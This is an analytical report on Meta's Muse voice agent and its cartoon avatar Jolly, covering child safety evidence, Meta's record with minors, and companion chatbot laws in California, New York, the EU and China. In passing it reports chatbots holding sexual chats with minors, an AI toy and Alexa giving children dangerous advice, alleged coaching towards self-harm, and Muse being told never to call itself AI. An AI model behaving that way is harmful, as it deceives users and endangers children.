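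But those six-year-olds weren't smoking, so researchers needed evidence about smokers to show that the cartoon affected use. *RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes Camel cigarettes to children* (DiFranza et al., 1991) reported that Camel's share of smokers under 18 had risen from 0.5% to 32.8% during the campaign. The figures came from different surveys, and some of those teenagers would have smoked another brand anyway, but they did measure use. Nobody has published anything comparable for Muse. Fairplay has a sensible reason to expect that Jolly appeals to children, and the next step would be a survey of minors on whether they have used Muse.

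TechRadar's experts went further than Fairplay's complaint about mascots. In November they warned that Muse and the forthcoming Muse Charm created severe risks for children and teenagers by combining a cuddly design with always-on microphones and ambient recording. The Charm, a keychain, had not yet gone on sale, so the warning about it was a prediction. The Charm's wake button suggests that it starts listening when its owner presses the button, but doesn't rule out other recording. According to TechRadar, the agent had also reached Japan and Singapore by November, although voice calls were available only in the United States.

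When Sataua, writing for Fortune, asked both companies about their mascots, OpenAI explained its design without addressing whether children might like it, and Meta didn't answer. Meta's best reply would be its age limit, but Fairplay thinks the mascot undermines that limit.

### When the child isn't the customer

A child can talk to Muse without their own account by picking up a parent's phone and tapping the phone icon. Age assurance at sign-up wouldn't prevent this, because the account belongs to an adult. The child would be talking to an agent that may have access to the parent's email, and Muse's requests for approval would go to the child. No one has reported such a case, and a phone's lock screen or a fingerprint check before payment would prevent some of them.

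The Charm makes this easier to imagine, because a parent could give it to a child without handing over a phone. TechRadar compared it to a Tamagotchi, the electronic pet that children carried in the 1990s. It is expensive for a present at $299, but parents do give children devices that cost a lot.

AI toys show how an age limit can fail in this way. On 23 November, Verghese (2026) announced in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* that more than 150 groups and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of one such toy, a plush bunny connected to ChatGPT and intended for children aged three and over. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13. In a test by the UK group Alliance 4 Children, the bunny suggested that a child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon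 removed the listing, but the toy was back 48 hours later under another seller.

Meta doesn't sell the Charm as a toy or advertise it for three-year-olds, so the bunny is evidence about age rules, not about Muse's behaviour. OpenAI's rule was clear, but ChatGPT still ended up in a toy for toddlers because the toy's buyer was an adult.

In its letter, the coalition asks companies to show that these products are safe before they reach children. That standard is reasonable for products sold for three-year-olds, but it would be much harder to apply to every adult product a child might borrow, since that would include most phones.

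### How many teenagers use AI for company?

The best-known figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The report is based on a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, more than a year before Muse existed.

Their questionnaire described AI companions as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk to, and distinguished them from assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks. Muse, as Meta describes it, would count as an assistant. But a teenager who had once complained to ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes.

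The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 people of the same ages narrower questions in September and October 2025. It published the results in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* and *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).

| What American teenagers reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used an AI companion | Common Sense Media | 72% |
| Use one at least a few times a month | Common Sense Media | 52% |
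| Use AI companions for social interaction or relationships | Common Sense Media | 33% |
| Use AI chatbots | Pew | 64% |
| Use AI chatbots every day | Pew | 28% |
| Have used a chatbot for casual conversation | Pew | 16% |
| Have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | Pew | 12% |

The two surveys must have measured different things, because more teenagers said they had used companions than said they use chatbots of any kind. Part of the gap is that the companion figure includes past use. Pew also found that only 9% used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, which suggests that many of the 72% who reported using companions were thinking of general chatbots or of something they tried once. Pew's 12% is a better estimate of how many teenagers turn to AI for comfort, though it may be low because people are embarrassed to admit it. Even 12% would be more than two million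 American teenagers.

In the Common Sense survey, 80% of the teenagers who had used AI companions spent more time with real friends than with AI. But about a third of these users had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI instead of a person, and 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. Some of that 31% may have felt this way partly because their conversations with friends weren't very satisfying.

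Younger children use chatbots too. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 for *Me, Myself & AI* (2025) and found that 64% had used chatbots. Of those, 35% said using one felt like talking to a friend.

None of these surveys asked about Muse or animated avatars, but their results make it likely that many minors would be interested in a talking character. A fifth of the teenagers in Pew's survey already used Meta AI, so they know where to find Meta's products.

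### What children make of a talking character

Adults know that Jolly is software, even if some of them enjoy forgetting it. Children are less consistent, and their answers change with age.

In *"Robovie, you'll have to go into the closet now"* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that operators secretly controlled. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it protested that it was scared. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be their friend, and just over half thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. The 15-year-olds attributed less to it than the younger children did. The children hadn't simply mistaken Robovie for a person, since few at any age thought a robot should be able to vote or earn wages.

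Children may also defer to a machine with a body. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, asked children aged seven to nine to compare the lengths of lines. Alone, they were right 87% of the time. When three small robots gave the same wrong answer first, the children's score fell to 75%, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Adults in the same situation ignored the robots.

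If a cartoon on a phone has a similar effect, a child may accept bad advice from Jolly that a parent would dismiss. But there were three robots, and they were physically in the room. A cartoon on a screen may be easier to contradict, or harder if it has been friendly to the child for weeks.

AI agents can give children harmful advice without having a face. *'No, Alexa, no!'* (Kurian, 2024) describes a 2021 case in which a ten-year-old asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge and it suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. The child's mother was there and shouted at it. According to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm. No court has yet tested that claim, which, like the Alexa case, concerns what the system told a child.

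Campaigners tend to go beyond this evidence. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) covers an advisory in which Fairplay said that AI toys prey on children's trust and disrupt their relationships. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky and the MIT professor Sherry Turkle endorsed the advisory, but it is not a study of what happens to children who own the toys.

Conversational agents can also benefit children. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), Xu and colleagues had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story. Those who answered a smart speaker's questions during the story understood it better than those who only listened, and about as well as those who had a human partner. The speaker asked only prepared questions about one story. It did not read email or present itself as a friend,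 and these limits may explain the good result.

The research gap appears to be larger for teenagers than for younger children. Teenagers are more likely to get past an age limit and are old enough to want privacy from their parents, but researchers recruited adults for the long trials of attachment to chatbots. A 15-year-old may realize sooner than a nine-year-old that a cartoon avatar isn't a person, and still confide in it late at night. There appears to be no published trial of how talking to a live, generated face for weeks affects teenagers.

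### Meta's record with minors

Much of the suspicion about Muse's age limit comes from Meta's earlier conduct with AI and social media.

The cases involving AI chatbots are closer to Muse. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots had sexual conversations even with testers whose accounts were registered to minors. Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured but also tightened its rules.

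Four months later, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info* (Horwitz, 2025, Reuters) described an internal document of more than 200 pages that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The document permitted chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The company called such examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which is hard to accept because the document itself set out the policy.

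The attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions soon cited the revelations in a letter to Meta and other AI companies (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025). *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) supported the Federal Trade Commission's decision in September 2025 to demand information from companies that offer AI companions. When Brazil also objected, Meta replied that it prohibited sexual role-play involving under-18s and did not allow AI characters to present as minors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's response on Brazil's demand to remove AI chatbots*.

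Meta then restricted teenagers' access in stages. In October 2025 it announced the PG-13 limits and a way for parents to block one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready, and would do the same for people who claimed to be adults but whom its software suspected of being younger. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. If Meta can apply that software to characters on Instagram, it can presumably apply it to Muse, at least for people who sign in with an account that has some history.

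In April 2026 Meta also let parents see the topics their teenagers raised with Meta AI. Fairplay replied in its *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics* (2026) that the company was again leaving parents to do the work, and accused it of encouraging teenagers to form unhealthy emotional connections with its bots in order to keep them on the platform. The group had already joined more than 80 others in asking Meta to withdraw AI chatbots from under-18s (Fairplay, *Meta must stop harming kids with AI chatbots*). Meta's stated policy on Muse is what the campaigners asked for, which is perhaps why they have shifted their criticism to the mascot and to enforcement.

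The largest legal payments concern social media. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and Mills reports that in August the court ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. The state's case was about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, but it also revealed internal documents about chatbots. Later in August Meta agreed to the settlement of about $18 billion with states, which according to Varghese sets strict limits for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram.

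These cases provide little evidence about whether an animated avatar harms anyone, but better evidence about whether to rely on Meta's word about who uses its products. Stonelake (2026), in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law*, argues that Meta has shown the settlement's requirements are feasible by accepting them. Stonelake is a former Meta marketing director who is suing the company, so she isn't neutral, but she makes a good point. Meta has agreed to find children on its social networks, so it will struggle to argue that it can't look for them on Muse.

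### Character.AI's ban

Meta has limited Muse to people aged 18 and over from the start, but Character.AI originally let teenagers talk freely to its characters. Several families sued Character.AI, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after months of conversations with one of them. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then.

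Character.AI said it would identify minors by combining its own age-estimation software with checks by Persona, an outside firm. Teenagers could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories with the characters.

Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025) described the announcement as promising but called for laws to make it a standard for every AI company, since others had usually failed to keep such promises. In September, Fairplay (2025) had been harsher about OpenAI's plan to keep teenagers on ChatGPT in a restricted version, saying that labelling something a teen version did not make it safe.

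The ban has a downside for teenagers, some of whom had used the characters for months. Suddenly losing a character can hurt an attached user of any age, which was one reason for the company to reduce teenagers' hours first. Meta can avoid this problem with Muse only by keeping minors out from the start. If it lets them in by mistake and finds them a year later, it will have to take away an agent that has stored personal details such as their friends' names.

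## What does the law require of an AI agent with a face?

Muse's age limit also matters legally, because many of the new American laws on AI companions mainly protect children. The United States has no federal law on companions, so the rules most likely to apply to Muse Voice are state laws. These cover AI systems that behave like people and keep up a relationship, whether or not they have a face. It is debatable whether Muse is such a system.

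### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people use in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses and that can meet people's "social needs", partly by having anthropomorphic features and keeping up a relationship from one conversation to the next. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, eight months before Muse came out.

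A company that offers a companion chatbot in California has to:

- tell people that it isn't human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- keep a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring the user to a crisis service, and publish the details online
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- report its crisis referrals to the state every year, starting on 1 July 2027

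The company has additional duties to users it knows are minors. It must tell them that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 10,000 people won such claims, the company would owe at least $10 million. But injury is hard to show when the violation is a missing notice.

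The last amendments weakened the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers dropped the three-hour reminders for everyone except known minors, limited the notice to cases where people would be misled, and replaced independent audits with self-reporting. Some supporters withdrew as a result.

### Does the definition cover Muse?

| Part of the law | How it applies to Muse |
|---|---|
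| An AI system that people use in ordinary language | Met |
| Adaptive, human-like responses | Almost certainly met |
| Capable of meeting social needs | Disputed |
| Able to sustain a relationship across interactions | Probably met, because Muse remembers earlier conversations |
| Exclusion for bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity | Disputed, but probably doesn't apply |
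| Exclusion for certain video game characters | Doesn't apply |
| Exclusion for some stand-alone voice devices | Doesn't apply to the app |
| Available to users in California | Met |

Meta would struggle to deny that Muse's responses are human-like. In its launch statement, Meta wrote that talking to Muse "works just like messaging another person", and the calls it introduced in November added a voice and a face that reacts.

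It is harder to tell whether Muse can meet someone's "social needs", a phrase the law doesn't define. The law covers what a system can do, whatever its maker designed or advertised it for. Muse gives personal advice and has played a sexual partner in typed conversations, so a court could easily find that it can meet those needs, even if Meta argued that Muse is for errands and that doing them in a friendly manner isn't friendship.

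Meta's better argument may be that this reading is too broad. Almost any general chatbot can comfort a lonely person for an evening, and a judge may doubt that lawmakers meant to regulate all of them as companions. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned businesses that the definition might cover virtual assistants and website chatbots, although the bill mainly targeted emotionally engaging chatbots.

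The productivity exclusion probably won't exempt Meta, because it covers only bots that people use solely for the listed purposes. Its phrase "productivity and analysis related to source information" might mean productivity in general or only work on documents. Under either reading, someone who calls Muse to talk about a quarrel with their sister is using it for something else.

The speaker exclusion is more relevant to the Muse Charm, which people control mainly by voice. But it covers only devices that don't sustain a relationship across interactions and are unlikely to produce emotional responses in their users. The Charm is a keychain that shows a cuddly character and gives access to an agent with a long memory, so it would have trouble meeting those conditions.

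The law therefore seems more likely than not to cover Muse, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

The face strengthens the case that the law covers Muse, because it is an obvious anthropomorphic feature. But so are Muse's name and chatty manner, and it would keep both, along with its memory, if the avatar were turned off.

### What SB 243 would change for callers

If Muse is a companion chatbot, the law requires fairly little of Meta toward its adult users. Meta would need the crisis procedure and the warning about minors, but it would have to tell users that Muse isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it was.

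Jolly could make that notice less necessary, because few people will mistake a fuzzy cartoon for a human. A realistic human avatar with a natural voice is more likely to mislead someone, but the caller has still opened an app for an AI agent and chosen the voice from a list. TIME found that Meta had told Muse never to call itself "AI" in voice mode. That instruction is hard to defend as honest design, but it would not break this part of the law on its own.

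The people most likely to be misled may be strangers Muse negotiates with for its user. Someone haggling over a used sofa might not know that an AI is writing the replies. SB 243 requires the notice when a "reasonable person interacting with" the chatbot would be misled, and that could include the buyer as well as the user. Another California law, from 2018, prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to encourage a sale.

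### Adam's Law and the age limit

On 10 September 2026, two days after Muse's release, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that OpenAI supported the bill. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

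The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the dispute about Muse applies here too. For children, the default settings limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is somewhat looser for users aged 16 and 17. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

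These rules would make Muse much less useful, because an agent that can't remember a conversation or tell its user that a task is finished is close to an ordinary chatbot. That gives Meta another reason not to offer a version for teenagers.

Most of the duties apply only to companies that let children use their products, but Meta would still have to either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. The main method of determining age relies on another California law, under which a phone's operating system or app store sends each app the user's age bracket. That helps if a parent set up the child's phone correctly, but not if the child has borrowed the parent's phone.

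From 1 July 2027, a company that excludes children must also publish a general description of how it complies with the age rules. If the law covers Muse, Meta will have to disclose some of what it has not yet explained about how it checks users' ages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Children and parents can sue too, but only over duties that apply to companies that allow children. A 15-year-old who got into Muse by lying about their age might therefore have no claim under this law, even if the agent harmed them.

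Adam's Law also appears to create a gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement duties don't start until July. For the first six months of 2027, California's companion laws may not require three-hour reminders for children. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records that lawmakers moved a stricter amendment to SB 243 to the inactive file on 30 August, so it did not fill the gap.

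### New York and other states

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, exactly a year before Muse Voice launched, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It protects adults as well as children, but its definition of a companion is narrower than California's.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To meet this definition, the system must remember earlier interactions, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Muse remembers earlier interactions and can discuss personal matters. It also messages people first, but a message such as a concert tip doesn't count as an emotional question.

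Meta has another defence in New York, where the law excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance. An advertisement with the slogan "AI that gets it done" is good evidence for that defence, so New York's law is less likely than California's to cover Muse.

If it did, the notice requirements would be stricter. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires the company to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must come at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing one. It can be spoken or written. There is no exception for obviously artificial characters, so even Jolly would need it. *N.Y. General Business § 1701* also requires a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The attorney general enforces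 these rules, and the law does not give users a right to sue.

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed another bill, S9051. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a ban on AI companions for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's title on the New York State Senate website refers more narrowly to companions "using features which are considered unsafe for minors". As of early December, there was no confirmation that the governor had signed it.

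Washington State passed a companion law in 2026 that takes effect in January 2027. It requires notices at the start of a conversation, then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

Other states may follow with different definitions. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August and warned that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder without protecting children well. Technology companies partly fund the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that published the report. The concern is still reasonable, because the same Muse call could legally count as a conversation with a companion chatbot in California and with an assistant in New York.

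### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages by a more reliable method than asking for a birth date. It would also require all chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. The bill defines companions as systems designed to encourage simulated friendship or emotional interaction, so Meta could make the same argument about its product's purpose as it can in New York. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the bill had become law.

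The House also passed a broader children's online safety package in June, by 267 votes to 117, after removing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, including measures on AI chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

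Two more bipartisan bills appeared in the Senate that summer:

- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set a national framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control on AI chatbots (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) covers its announcement).
- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require safeguards for parents and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

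All of these proposals concern children. Apart from the GUARD Act's reminders, they would do little for a lonely 40-year-old who calls Muse every night. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and use what people say in conversations. The inquiry is a study, so it involves no accusation of lawbreaking, and the orders came a year before Muse existed.

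The FTC does not appear to have published its findings, and these studies can take years. It ordered social media and video companies to provide information in December 2020 and published the resulting report in September 2024.

The FTC can act against Meta over Muse without a new law, because it already has power over unfair and deceptive practices. If Meta broke its promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, for example, the FTC could pursue the company without deciding whether Muse is a companion.

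### The European Union and China

Muse Voice isn't available in the European Union, but the EU's AI Act would apply if Meta launched it there. Since August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Jolly would probably fall under that exception, but a realistic human avatar might not.

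The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A character that looks sad when its user hangs up probably doesn't meet that test. Regulators would have a stronger case if the character used that sadness to make a vulnerable person keep spending money they couldn't afford. The Act separately prohibits exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm, but it doesn't list loneliness.

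The Act also requires companies to put a machine-readable mark on generated audio and video, which would include Muse's voice and avatar. It gives people a right to know when a system is identifying their emotions from biometric data, which can include their voices. If Muse inferred from a caller's tone that they were sad, Meta might have to tell the caller that Muse was detecting their emotions, even on a voice-only call.

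China regulates this kind of product more directly. Its rules on human-like interactive AI, which took effect in July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, sound or video. Companies must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and respond to signs of dependence. The rules probably wouldn't apply to a simple booking agent, but they might apply to one that offered comfort every evening.

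| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reminders | Does it apply only to systems with a face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | If people would be misled; every three hours for known minors | No, but a face may count as an anthropomorphic feature |
| Adam's Law | Main duties start in July 2027 | Periodic for children, with no fixed interval | No, it uses SB 243's definition |
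| New York's companion law | In force | At the start and every three hours | No |
| Washington's companion law | Starts in January 2027 | At the start and every three hours, or hourly for minors | No |
| GUARD Act | Proposed | At the start and every 30 minutes | No |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure duty in force | A notice, unless it is obvious | No, but generated video needs a mark |
| China's rules | In force | A clear notice, and a break reminder after two hours | No |

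Lawmakers have good reason not to write a law that applies only to AI agents with a face. A company could avoid such a law by replacing the character with a glowing circle, and people became attached to text chatbots long before Muse had an avatar.

### Do reminders and break prompts work?

Researchers appear not to have published a trial that randomly gave some users of an AI companion these legal reminders for several weeks and then compared their attachment with that of users who didn't get them. The available evidence is on related questions.

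Many people who become attached haven't forgotten that they are talking to software, so a reminder would work less well for them. In *Psychological, relational, and emotional effects of self-disclosure after conversations with a chatbot* (2018), Ho, Hancock and Miner had 98 people talk to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote the replies in both cases. Participants benefited about as much from talking about their feelings whether they thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. The conversations were short, so the result concerns immediate relief more than attachment.

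*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by people, but that recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Feeling heard is part of how AI companions relieve loneliness, so if reminding users that they are talking to an AI weakened their attachment in this way, it might also take away some of the comfort.

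*Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that frequent reminders could distress isolated people. Someone who has just confided in their only "friend" may not feel better when told that it can't care about them. The paper also points out that some people confide in chatbots because they aren't human and won't judge or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage the closeness that lawmakers want it to prevent.

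This argument draws on related research, and nobody has shown how often the harm occurs. It is a better objection to repeated interruptions than to a single notice. People have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing does not change their attachment, and a company can tell them once, calmly, at the start. A notice timed to appear after three hours could also interrupt a conversation about suicide, when a crisis line's number would be much more useful.

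Most people will also never get a second reminder, because these laws require one only after three hours of a continuing interaction. It might reach some very heavy users, but someone who calls Muse for 40 minutes every night could become dependent on it without ever getting a second reminder.

Evidence from other products suggests that break prompts have little effect. *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the message was introduced, but that was still only about one in a hundred. According to internal TikTok documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, which NPR reported on in 2024, a tool that prompted teenagers about their time on the app cut their average use from about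 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

A conversation with Muse may be easier to stop than using either product, because both give people something new every few seconds, but it may be harder if hanging up feels rude.

Trials of colder and warmer models by Kirk and colleagues, and an experiment on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues, provide better evidence for changing how the AI behaves. Adam's Law does some of this for children by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering them excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks. California's companion laws have no equivalent for adults.

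The effect of a break prompt may also depend on how it is delivered. Callers can easily miss a written notice if they aren't looking at the phone. Muse could suggest the break aloud instead, but if Jolly looked disappointed while doing so, the caller might stay to cheer it up.
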